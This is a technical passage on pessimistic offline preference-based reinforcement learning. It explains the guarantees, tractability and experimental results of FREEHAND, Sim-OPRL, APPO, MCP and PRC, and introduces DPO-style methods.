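As in the linear case, if the set contains the true reward, the learned policy falls short of the target by at most the difference between the target's true gain over $\mu$ and its worst-case gain. The factors in the bound limit that difference.

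The coverage factor $C$ compares a reward function's error on the target policy with its error on the data. Write $e_r(\tau,\tau')$ for the true difference in reward between two trajectories minus the difference under $r$. Then

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\mu}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

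$C$ is large if some reward in the class predicts the recorded comparisons well but badly undervalues the target policy. It is zero if the target is $\mu$, so the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the policy that generated the data. For linear rewards, a version of $C$ that averages over the recorded comparisons is never larger than the matrix norm in Zhu and colleagues' bound, and FREEHAND recovers their result up to logarithmic factors.

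The factor $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\gamma$ in the linear bound. It reaches about 22,000 if rewards can differ by 10, and the number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$. If each step of a task can add a fixed amount of reward, $r_{\max}$ grows with the number of steps, so $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The term $\log\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards with $d$ features, it grows roughly as $d\log n$. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, that is about 47,000 if the constants are 1. Since $\zeta$ is the same size, the confidence set would be very large. A reward function that treats every comparison as a coin toss has a loss of about 69,000, so the set would include it unless the best reward had a loss below about 22,000, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 80% for the recorded choices. As in the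 linear case, the theorem supports the form of the method more than any particular numerical setting.

When the dynamics of the environment are also unknown, Zhan and colleagues fit a transition model for each step by maximum likelihood and build a second confidence set in the same way. The policy then maximises its worst case over both sets. This adds

$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log\big(H\,\mathcal{N}_P(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

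to the bound, where $H$ is the number of steps, $\mathcal{N}_P$ is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes, and $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the target policy's individual steps. Text generation doesn't need this second set, because the next state is simply the text so far plus the new token.

### Why the data must cover whole trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards usually needs only per-step coverage. The data must contain each state and action that the target policy produces, at the right step and often enough, but these can come from different trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is not enough when annotators compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

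A two-step version of a case from their proof shows why. At each step the policy goes left or right. The data contain only the trajectories left-right and right-left, in equal numbers. Of the two possible reward functions, one gives 1 for each step to the left and the other gives 1 for each step to the right.

| Trajectory | Total if left pays | Total if right pays | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
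| Left, left | 2 | 0 | no |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Right, right | 0 | 2 | no |

Each action occurs in half of the records at each step, so the per-step ratio is only 2. But the two recorded trajectories have equal totals under both reward functions, so each is equally likely to be preferred whichever function is true, and more data cannot help. Any policy's totals under the two reward functions add up to 2, while the best policy for each function earns 2. The policy's two losses therefore also add up to 2, and every learner loses at least 1 on average under one of the functions. With observed rewards, a learner would find out from a single trajectory which direction is rewarded.

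Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio, over whole trajectories, of the target policy's probability to the data's. Here it is infinite because "left, left" never occurs in the data. Even when it is finite, it can be far larger than per-step coverage, because ratios multiply along the trajectory. If a target policy gives each token of a response a probability 10% higher than the data policy does, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 13,800. When $\mu$ is the distribution of one side of the recorded pairs, $C$ is at most the square root of this ratio, which is 117 in this example. $C$ reaches that limit if the class contains every possible function, and it can be much smaller if rewards generalise from one trajectory to another.

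Zhan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid some dependence on trajectory coverage. For a trajectory ratio of $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and enough data, every algorithm has a loss of at least order $\sqrt{(C_{\mathrm{tr}}-1)/n}$ on some problem. The upper bound nearly matches this lower bound in its dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n$.

A variant of FREEHAND avoids this problem by using a different kind of feedback, in which annotators compare single actions by how well things would go if all later actions were optimal. It needs no confidence set and picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. Its guarantee requires that near-ties between the best action and others are rare, and that one side of the comparisons covers every action. The guarantee also replaces $r_{\max}$ in $\kappa$ with a bound on the advantage of one action over another, which can be much smaller. However,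 annotators must judge the long-run consequences of a single step, which for a language model could mean rating one token by the best text that might follow it.

### What "intractable" means

Computing FREEHAND's policy involves nested optimisation problems, starting with an outer search over policies. For each candidate policy, a second search finds the least favourable reward in the confidence set, and if the dynamics are unknown, a third finds the least favourable transition model. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as "tri-level constrained optimization". The constraint also depends on $\ell(\hat r)$, which requires another optimisation to compute.

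If the reward is linear, the loss is convex in the weights, so the confidence set is convex and standard solvers can find the least favourable reward for a given policy. If the reward is a neural network, the loss is not convex in the weights, and the weights that satisfy the constraint may form several separate regions. Gradient descent may then stop before finding the least favourable reward. The value it returns is then too high and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's true value, so the method becomes too optimistic, which is the error that pessimism should prevent.

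Developers also cannot find one least favourable reward in advance and reuse it, because they have to search again each time training changes the policy. In the three-response example, the least favourable reward for "always A" assigns C a value of 4.49, while the one for "always C" assigns it −1.

Zhan and colleagues call the planning step "computationally hard in general", and Kang and Oh call it intractable, but neither paper proves a hardness theorem. They mean that nobody knows an efficient method for general reward classes. Even a proof of worst-case hardness would tell us little about how hard the step is in practice. The maximum-likelihood step already faces this kind of hardness, since training even very small neural networks is NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers routinely train reward models.

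Theorists therefore often use a relative standard called oracle efficiency. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes only a modest number of calls to a standard training routine, which is assumed to find the optimum, and does little other computation. In PbRL, the natural routines are fitting a reward to comparisons and training a policy on a given reward. FREEHAND's search for the lowest value within a likelihood constraint is neither. Assuming a routine for one part of an algorithm is also not enough if another part is hard to compute. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) assumes a routine that learns the environment's dynamics accurately for every policy in a class. But to decide which trajectories annotators should compare, its algorithm must repeatedly find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions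 that the data have missed. Kang and Oh regard this search as intractable too.

For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)] + \alpha\,\ell(r).$$

Gradient methods can optimise this directly. Each reward-model update lowers the reward of the policy's trajectories, raises the reward of the reference trajectories and fits the comparisons. Each policy update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Zhan and colleagues give neither a theorem nor an experiment for this version.

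One difficulty is that the correct multiplier $\alpha$ depends on the policy. In the three-response example, the penalty reproduces the constraint with $\zeta = 2$ if $\alpha$ is 0.027 for "always A" and 0.99 for "always C". If $\alpha$ is 0.99 for both, "always C" scores 0.49 and "always A" 0.47, so the relaxed method prefers the worst response. If $\alpha$ is 0.027 for both, it prefers "always A" by a wide margin. Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO, also replaces the set with a game between the policy and a reward model, but it uses a different penalty, for which Kang and Oh prove a guarantee.

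### Penalising the width of the set

The same obstacle arises when an algorithm uses the confidence set to compute a penalty instead of a worst case. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that has a fixed log of trajectories without rewards and can ask annotators a limited number of questions. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, fits a model of the environment to the log and finds policies that would be optimal under some reward in the confidence set. It then selects the two policies whose trajectories would be most uncertain to compare, simulates a trajectory from each and asks an annotator which is better.

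The final policy maximises the estimated reward minus penalties for uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics. The reward penalty for a trajectory is the width of the confidence set,

$$u_R(\tau) = \max_{r_1, r_2 \in \mathcal{R}} |r_1(\tau) - r_2(\tau)|.$$

In the three-response example, with B fixed at 0, the width is 0.4 for A and 8 for C. The penalised rewards are 0.6 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C, so the policy chooses A. Computing the width requires finding the highest and lowest rewards that the set allows for each trajectory. For neural networks, this involves the same non-convex constraint as FREEHAND.

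Simulating trajectories from promising policies removes the reward-coverage factor from the guarantee, because the new comparisons cover those policies. The log must still cover the optimal policy well enough for the dynamics model to be accurate. The analysis also assumes that every optimisation problem is solved exactly.

In their implementation of Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues replace the confidence set with several reward networks, each trained on a random resample of the comparisons, and use the networks' average as the reward estimate. The penalty for reward uncertainty is the largest disagreement between any two networks, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. An ensemble of transition models supplies a second penalty in the same way. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise the penalised reward. Pace and colleagues explain that in the theory, the size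 of the confidence sets controls the degree of pessimism, but that nobody can estimate that size exactly.

A few networks will usually disagree by less than the full width of the set. If five networks' estimates of C varied independently with its standard error of 2, their largest disagreement would average about 4.7, compared with a width of 8. The developer can adjust the weight to compensate, but only if they know the size of the shortfall. Pace and colleagues show that the penalised objective is a lower bound on the true value when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, but resampling alone does not ensure good calibration.

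The experiments measured how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a 0–100 scale. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Sim-OPRL needed about 225, while an earlier method that asks about the most uncertain pairs in the log needed about 642. In a simulated running task, Sim-OPRL needed 50 and the earlier method 71. These results mainly support Sim-OPRL's way of choosing questions. Evidence for pessimism itself comes from a small synthetic problem, where removing pessimism from the final policy lowered performance.

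## APPO: replacing the confidence set with a game against the reward model

Like FREEHAND, Kang and Oh's Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO) evaluates a policy by its worst-case gain over the data policy. It replaces FREEHAND's confidence set with a reward model trained to minimise the policy's gain, with a penalty for moving away from the maximum-likelihood reward. Each step is ordinary neural-network training, and the learned policy provably approaches the best policy if the data cover the best policy's trajectories. The proof assumes that training finds exact minima.

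### The game

Write a policy's gain over the data policy $\mu$, under a reward $r$, as

$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)].$$

For each policy, the reward model, or adversary, looks for the reward

$$r_\pi = \arg\min_r \big\{\, G_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r;\hat r) \,\big\},$$

and the policy maximises $G_{r_\pi}(\pi)$. The loss $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far $r$ is from the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$. A large $\lambda$ holds the adversary close to $\hat r$, and a small $\lambda$ lets it assume the worst, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more pessimism.

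Kang and Oh took the idea from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) treats methods that train a model of the environment against the policy as a separate family from those that subtract an explicit uncertainty penalty. Pessimism is implicit in the adversarial methods because they don't compute an uncertainty for any action.

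### Why the likelihood is the wrong penalty

Kang and Oh reject an obvious choice for $\mathcal{E}$, the excess loss, which measures how much worse $r$ fits the comparisons than $\hat r$ does, on average. Using it would resemble turning FREEHAND's constraint into a penalty. Their reason is that the penalty lacks the multiplier that would make it equivalent to the constraint, and without that multiplier there is no guarantee.

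An example with two responses shows the problem. Suppose the data policy gives A and B equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and annotators have compared them so many times that $\hat r$ is exact. If the policy answers A with probability $a$, lowering A's reward by one unit gains the adversary $a - 0.5$. The excess loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the reward barely raises it, and the adversary always makes one. With a weight of 1 on the average loss, the game settles with the adversary giving A and B equal rewards and the policy answering A 73% of the time. The policy therefore earns an average true reward of 0.73 instead of 1. More comparisons would not help, because the average loss is already what unlimited data would give. The weight would have to grow as $\sqrt n$ with the number of comparisons to reproduce the shrinking confidence set.

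Kang and Oh use the trajectory-pair loss instead:

$$\mathcal{E}(r;\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\{r(\tau)-r(\tau')\} - \{\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\}\big|\Big].$$

The loss measures how much $r$ and $\hat r$ differ in the total-reward difference they assign to two trajectories drawn from the data policy. Shifting every reward by the same amount therefore does not change the loss. Estimating it requires no annotators, since any recorded pair of trajectories can be used.

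The absolute value matters because its slope does not shrink to zero near the origin. In the two-response case, half of the pairs contain one A and one B, so lowering A's reward by one unit adds a penalty of $0.5\lambda$, while the gain is at most 0.5. If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the adversary's best choice is to leave A's reward unchanged, and the policy moves to "always A". A fixed $\lambda$ can therefore work for any amount of data.

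### A limit on probability ratios

In the three-response example, a random pair from the data policy contains exactly one C with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. If the adversary lowers C's reward by one unit, it therefore incurs a penalty of $0.0198\lambda$ and gains the policy's probability of C minus 0.01. At $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 0.099, so the adversary lowers C's reward once the policy answers C more than about 10.9% of the time. Lowering A's reward by one unit would incur a penalty of 2.5 and gain at most 0.5, so the adversary never does so.

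More generally, if the data policy gives a response with probability $q$, the adversary attacks it only when

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{q} > 1 + 2\lambda(1-q).$$

The penalty thus acts as a limit on probability ratios, at about $1+2\lambda$ for rare responses. Below the limit, the policy is chosen as if the estimated reward were correct. C has the highest estimate, so the policy raises C's probability until its ratio reaches the limit and answers A the rest of the time, provided that the reward class allows C's reward to fall below A's.

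| λ | Probability of A | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The theorem below requires a $\lambda$ somewhat larger than the trajectory ratio of the best policy, which is 2 for "always A". Such a $\lambda$ gives a true reward of about 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy and 0.95 for FREEHAND. With $\lambda = 50$, APPO no longer protects against errors in the reward estimate.

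The limit doesn't depend on how many comparisons support the estimate for C. Even if annotators had compared C a million times and its reward really were 3, APPO with $\lambda = 5$ would answer C only 10.9% of the time. Buckman and colleagues would call this penalty proximal. The limit is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that APPO matches a policy whose ratio is below $\lambda$. The developer must therefore guess how well the data cover a good policy, and a guess that is too high allows overestimated responses.

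The calculation assumes the adversary can change C's reward alone. A neural network that lowers C's reward will usually also lower the rewards of similar responses, so in practice the limit applies to groups of responses and has no simple formula.

### Two algorithms

The first version, APPO-rollout, is for settings where the dynamics are known or the learner can try policies in the environment without asking for new comparisons. It fits $\hat r$ to the comparisons and starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Each round then has four steps:

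1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories.
2. Find the reward that minimises the policy's average reward, minus that of the recorded trajectories, plus $\lambda$ times the trajectory-pair loss.
3. Estimate the action values of the current policy, meaning the total reward that should follow from each action in each state.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by the exponential of its value times a small step size, and rescale.

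After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies.

APPO itself handles unknown dynamics and needs no new trajectories. It relies on an identity called the performance difference lemma. If $f_h(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, under policy $\pi$ and reward $r$, then

$$G_r(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f_h(s,\pi) - f_h(s,a)\big],$$

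where $f_h(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s$. The left side involves trajectories that $\pi$ would produce, but the right side involves only recorded states. Values also determine rewards, because the reward for a step is the value of the action minus the expected value of the next state:

$$r_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big].$$

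The adversary can therefore choose the value function $f$ directly, and this equation then determines the reward. Each round of APPO trains $f$ to lower the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded actions, while keeping the implied rewards close to $\hat r$, as measured by the trajectory-pair loss. APPO computes the expectation over next states with a transition model fitted to the data. The policy update then uses $f$, so APPO does not need to estimate action values separately. In a one-step task, such as giving a single response to a prompt, values and rewards are the same.

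### The guarantee

Kang and Oh make four assumptions:

- The reward class contains the true reward, and total rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$.
- The class of transition models contains the true dynamics.
- The class of value functions contains the values of every policy under every reward in the class.
- The best policy's trajectory ratio $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is finite.

The reward must also be a sum over steps, whereas FREEHAND allows any function of the whole trajectory. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $m$ the number of unlabelled trajectory pairs, and $|\mathcal{G}_1|$, $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{P}|$ the sizes of the classes of single-step rewards, values and transitions. If $\lambda$ is larger than $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ but of the same order, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the suboptimality, in true reward without a KL term, is at most a constant times

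$$C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H\log(|\mathcal{G}_1|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal{F}|/\delta),\,\log(H|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)\}}{m}} \;+\; r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The three terms shrink with more comparisons, more unlabelled trajectories and more rounds, respectively. Covering numbers can replace the sizes of infinite classes.

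The proof shows what the game achieves. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and let $\pi_t$ and $r_t$ be the policy and the adversary's reward in round $t$. The loss of $\pi_t$ splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{G_{r^*}(\pi^*) - G_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - G_{r_t}(\pi^*) + G_{r_t}(\pi_t) - G_{r^*}(\pi_t)}_{\text{effect of the adversary}} + \underbrace{G_{r_t}(\pi^*) - G_{r_t}(\pi_t)}_{\text{policy's regret}}.$$

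The first part concerns only the best policy, which the data cover. The third becomes small on average over the rounds, by a standard result for exponential updates. In the second, the adversary undervalues $\pi^*$ by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\mathcal{E}(r_t;\hat r)$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r_t;\hat r)$ that it paid. The adversary could also have chosen the true reward. Since it chose $r_t$, its objective under $r_t$ must be at least as low, so

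$$G_{r_t}(\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r_t;\hat r) \le G_{r^*}(\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^*;\hat r).$$

The second part is therefore at most $\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^*;\hat r)$, which is small because $\hat r$ predicts differences between recorded trajectories well. No step requires data on the learned policy's responses.

The bounds for APPO and FREEHAND agree in their dependence on $n$, $\kappa$ and the size of the reward class but differ in coverage, although Kang and Oh state that the two methods need the same number of comparisons. FREEHAND's coverage factor is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$, so the number of comparisons it needs grows at most in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, while APPO's grows with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2$. The extra factor comes from $\lambda$. For the 100-token response discussed earlier, with a ratio of about 13,800, the coverage term in the number of comparisons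 is at most 13,800 for FREEHAND and about 190 million for APPO. Kang and Oh note that a ratio of reward errors can replace $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, which helps if rewards generalise well, but their proof uses average absolute errors, for which this ratio can be as large as $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

APPO also needs more unlabelled data than FREEHAND. The number of trajectories needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ for APPO, against $1/\epsilon^2$ for FREEHAND, so halving the error takes 16 times as many instead of four. APPO needs more because its estimates must hold for every policy that $T$ rounds could produce. The logarithm of the number of such policies grows with $T$, which grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. With ten steps, a total reward of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, APPO's leading term is about a billion trajectories before constants and logarithms. FREEHAND's is 10,000 times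 the square of its transition-coverage factor.

For text generation, where the dynamics are known, APPO-rollout replaces recorded trajectories with fresh samples from the policy in every round. This avoids the $1/\epsilon^4$ requirement on recorded data, and the new samples require computation but no annotation.

### Is the game tractable?

Kang and Oh call APPO computationally efficient because it consists of two standard optimisations, one for the value function and one for the policy. They acknowledge that the value-function problem is generally non-convex, but their theorem assumes that the algorithm solves it exactly in every round, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. FREEHAND's search for the least favourable reward has the same difficulty. APPO therefore removes FREEHAND's likelihood constraint and nested optimisation, but it still has to solve a non-convex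 problem.

The proof allows for imperfect training. It uses exact minimisation only to compare the adversary's choice with the value function of the true reward. If training ends with a worse objective than this benchmark, the bound for that round grows by the difference. A local minimum adds nothing to the bound if it is at least as good as the benchmark, but nobody can check this in practice because the true reward is unknown. When the objective is worse than the benchmark, the policy may become too optimistic, as with FREEHAND.

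If values are linear in known features and each step has a transition model, the adversary's objective is convex, since it combines linear terms with absolute values of linear terms. Standard solvers can then minimise it. For neural networks, APPO is only oracle-efficient, meaning that it is efficient if given an oracle that minimises this particular objective. It also needs many oracle calls. With ten steps, ten actions, a maximum total reward of 1 and a target error of 0.1, the formula for $T$ gives about 23,000 rounds if its constant is 1.

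The version that Kang and Oh ran differs from the one in the theorem in several ways. It takes one gradient step per round on each network, uses the next recorded state in place of a transition model, and trains two value networks to stabilise learning. It also adds an entropy term to the policy's objective and returns a recent policy instead of the mixture. Finally, it puts the weight on the adversarial term instead of the loss and sets it to 0.03. This corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 33, but that value does not apply to the three-response example because the practical version averages over single steps and compares short segments. A training run of 250,000 steps took three to four hours on one consumer graphics card.

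### Model-based Conservative Planning and the claim to be first

Kang and Oh describe APPO as, to their knowledge, the first offline PbRL algorithm with both a statistical guarantee and a practical implementation. The claim concerns general reward classes, since Zhu and colleagues already had a computable method for linear rewards. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) similarly describes Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP) as the first algorithm that is provably sample-efficient and tractable when the data cover only some policies and the dynamics are unknown.

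Wang and Zhou treat APPO as concurrent work and object that it needs either known dynamics or a value class containing all the relevant value functions. The second condition is restrictive because the class must suit every policy that might arise during training. They also write that APPO does not guarantee near-optimal performance under partial coverage, but this conflicts with Kang and Oh's theorem and with Wang and Zhou's own comparison table, which lists such a guarantee for APPO. The difference between the claims is therefore the value class assumption.

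In MCP, the adversary chooses a reward and a transition model together:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r,\,P}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,P)}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[r(\tau)] + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{E}_1(r) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_2(P).$$

The penalty $\mathcal{E}_1$ is APPO's trajectory-pair loss, computed on the labelled pairs. $\mathcal{E}_2$ measures how far $P$'s probabilities for the recorded next states differ from those of the maximum-likelihood model. The learner decides which actions to favour by simulating the policy in the adversary's model, so it does not train a value function.

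MCP's data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^4$, but its bound contains a factor $M_P$ that APPO's lacks. $M_P$ is the largest ratio, over all rounds, of the transition model's error on the current policy's states and actions to its error on the data. It measures how well the data cover the policies that the algorithm produces. Nobody can know it before training, and it may be very large if a policy moves far from the data. The choice of $\lambda_2$ in the theorem also depends on it. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the sequence of policies affects the bound, so MCP's guarantee depends on more than single-policy coverage. APPO avoids this factor but needs the value class. When the dynamics are known, the factor disappears and MCP's reward game is almost the same as APPO-rollout's.

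### Robot-arm experiments

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The recorded data came from the training of agents that succeeded about half the time. They labelled 500 or 1,000 pairs of 25-step segments using the simulator's true reward, preferring the segment with the higher reward and counting pairs within 12.5 points as ties. The labels therefore contain none of the random error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Some offline methods do well even with a meaningless reward, so Kang and Oh chose datasets on which random or constant rewards fail.

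The most informative baseline, MR, uses the same learned reward as APPO but trains the policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. IQL learns only from recorded actions, so MR already tends to avoid unfamiliar ones. Wang and Zhou later ran MCP on the same tasks and copied the other scores from earlier papers. The table gives success rates in percent, with results for 500 comparisons before the slash and for 1,000 after it. The true-reward column shows IQL trained without preference learning.

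| Task | True reward | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 / 8 | 54 / 59 | 56 / 63 |
| Button press, wall | 56 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 70 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 / 69 | 81 / 81 | 39 / 48 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 / 27 | 18 / 34 | 7 / 11 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 / 88 | 27 / 17 | 11 / 21 |
| Sweep into | 79 | 28 / 26 | 24 / 18 | 33 / 34 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 / 98 | 88 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
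| Lever pull | 98 | 79 / 89 | 76 / 77 | 80 / 83 |
| Mean | 86 | 49 / 51 | 54 / 56 | 49 / 54 |

APPO has a higher mean than MR but beats it in only eight of the 16 settings. Its lead comes from the two button-press tasks, where MR almost always fails. On the other six tasks, MR averages 64% and 66%, against 52% and 54% for APPO. APPO trails MR most on sweeping, where it succeeds 17% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and MR succeeds 88% of the time. Three other baselines have lower means than both APPO and MR. Preference Transformer, which lets the reward depend on earlier steps, averages 41% and 39%. Of the two methods without a separate reward model, IPL averages 24% and 30%, and DPPO averages 15% and 16%.

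These differences are hard to attribute to pessimism about rewards, because APPO and MR also use different reinforcement-learning algorithms. On dial turning and the walled button press, APPO outperformed even IQL with the true reward. Better handling of reward uncertainty cannot explain that result, because IQL had no reward uncertainty to handle. When Kang and Oh varied the weight on the adversarial term, APPO learned over a wide range of values, and tuning made its results better and more stable. On a second set of recordings, which included expert behaviour, APPO beat MR on dial turning by 32% to 16% with 500 comparisons and by 39% to 26% with 1,000.

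Wang and Zhou report that MCP has the best average rank, 2.25 against 2.81 for APPO. MCP does better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but most of the margins are small relative to the variation between runs, and Wang and Zhou used only three runs per task. MCP's mean success rate is lower than APPO's at both sizes, mainly because of dial turning.

In additional tests on the lever task, MCP hardly learned when they removed either penalty. They interpret this as evidence that the penalties prevent over-optimism. In the objective as they write it, however, removing a penalty frees the adversary and makes the method more pessimistic, so the result shows that unlimited pessimism fails. Raising $\lambda_1$ is a better test of whether pessimism helps, because it holds the adversary closer to the estimated reward. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered success from 99% to 86% on drawer opening and from 31%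 to 20% on "sweep into". Some pessimism about the reward therefore seems to help on these tasks, though the runs varied widely at the higher setting.

### Restricting the actions instead

If the adversary's main effect is to limit departures from the data, a developer could impose such a limit directly. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, do this with a method called PRC. They train one network to imitate the recorded behaviour and another to predict rewards from the comparisons. Standard reinforcement learning then maximises the estimated reward, but only over the actions

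$$\mathcal{A}'(s) = \{a : \pi_b(a|s) \ge p\},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the imitation policy and $p$ a threshold. This is equivalent to an infinite penalty on every action below the threshold and none on the others. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Xu and colleagues replace the rule with a box around the imitation policy's action, and the size of the box sets the degree of pessimism.

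In the three-response example, any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.49 excludes C, so the policy always answers A and earns the highest possible reward. A threshold of 0.01 or less admits C, and the policy always answers C. Like APPO's limit, the rule does not account for how many comparisons support an estimate. It also cannot apply to whole texts, because every long response has a tiny probability. A language-model version would need a threshold on individual tokens.

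Xu and colleagues do not prove a bound on PRC's loss. They tested PRC on simulated walking and running with three robot bodies, using three datasets of different quality for each. The scores below are means over the nine datasets, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 81 |
| PRC | 74 |
| IQL with the learned reward | 65 |
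| IPL | 61 |
| Learned reward with a KL penalty | 59 |
| Learned reward with no penalty | 58 |
| Imitation only | 49 |

PRC had the highest score among the preference-based methods on seven of the nine datasets. On the other two, both for the one-legged hopper, it lost to the KL penalty by 71 to 73.5 and by 47 to 53. In Xu and colleagues' training curves, PRC's estimated and true performance rose together. Training with the KL penalty or no penalty sometimes led to overoptimisation, in which estimated and true performance moved in opposite directions.

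These results come from an easier setting than APPO's. Xu and colleagues estimated rewards from a million labelled pairs, at least a thousand times as many as in the Meta-World tests. Their learner also trained in the simulator during the reinforcement-learning step, where it received estimated rewards but real transitions. They report the best policy found at any point in training, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. Reporting only the best policy hides any later decline, so it probably inflates the results of methods that overoptimise more than it inflates PRC's.

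Restricting single actions may not be enough when a task has several steps. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give an example in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The recorded routes are 1–3–5 and 1–4–6, which start from state 1, and 2–4–5, which starts from state 2. A learner can combine parts of the last two into 1–4–5, a route that nobody recorded or compared. If the reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of the true 2, this route looks better than 1–3–5, which is actually the best. Every action on the unrecorded route occurs in the data, so a filter on actions would allow it.

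Tu and colleagues therefore first train the policy to imitate recorded trajectories, conditioned on their total estimated reward, and then gradually increase the weight on estimated action values. This favours complete trajectories early in training and later lets the policy combine parts of them in new ways.

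## VPO and RPO: adding the policy's value to the reward likelihood

APPO has to train an adversary against the policy in every round. Two methods from 2024 avoid this by adding a KL penalty to the game, which gives the best policy for any given reward a formula. Each method can then train on a single loss, which is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss plus a term that raises the probability of responses from a chosen distribution. The methods are Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), from Mei and colleagues, and Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Neither method estimates uncertainty, yet both lower uncertain rewards more than well-measured ones. The size of the reduction depends on a weight that the developer chooses, and a badly chosen distribution can reverse the effect.

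### The DPO loss

DPO expresses the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term in $Z(x)$ that cancels from reward differences. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

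If the policy class is rich enough and training finds the minimum, DPO produces the same policy as fitting the maximum-likelihood reward and then optimising it exactly. DPO therefore inherits that reward's errors. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the DPO policy answers C 98% of the time and earns a true reward of −0.97.

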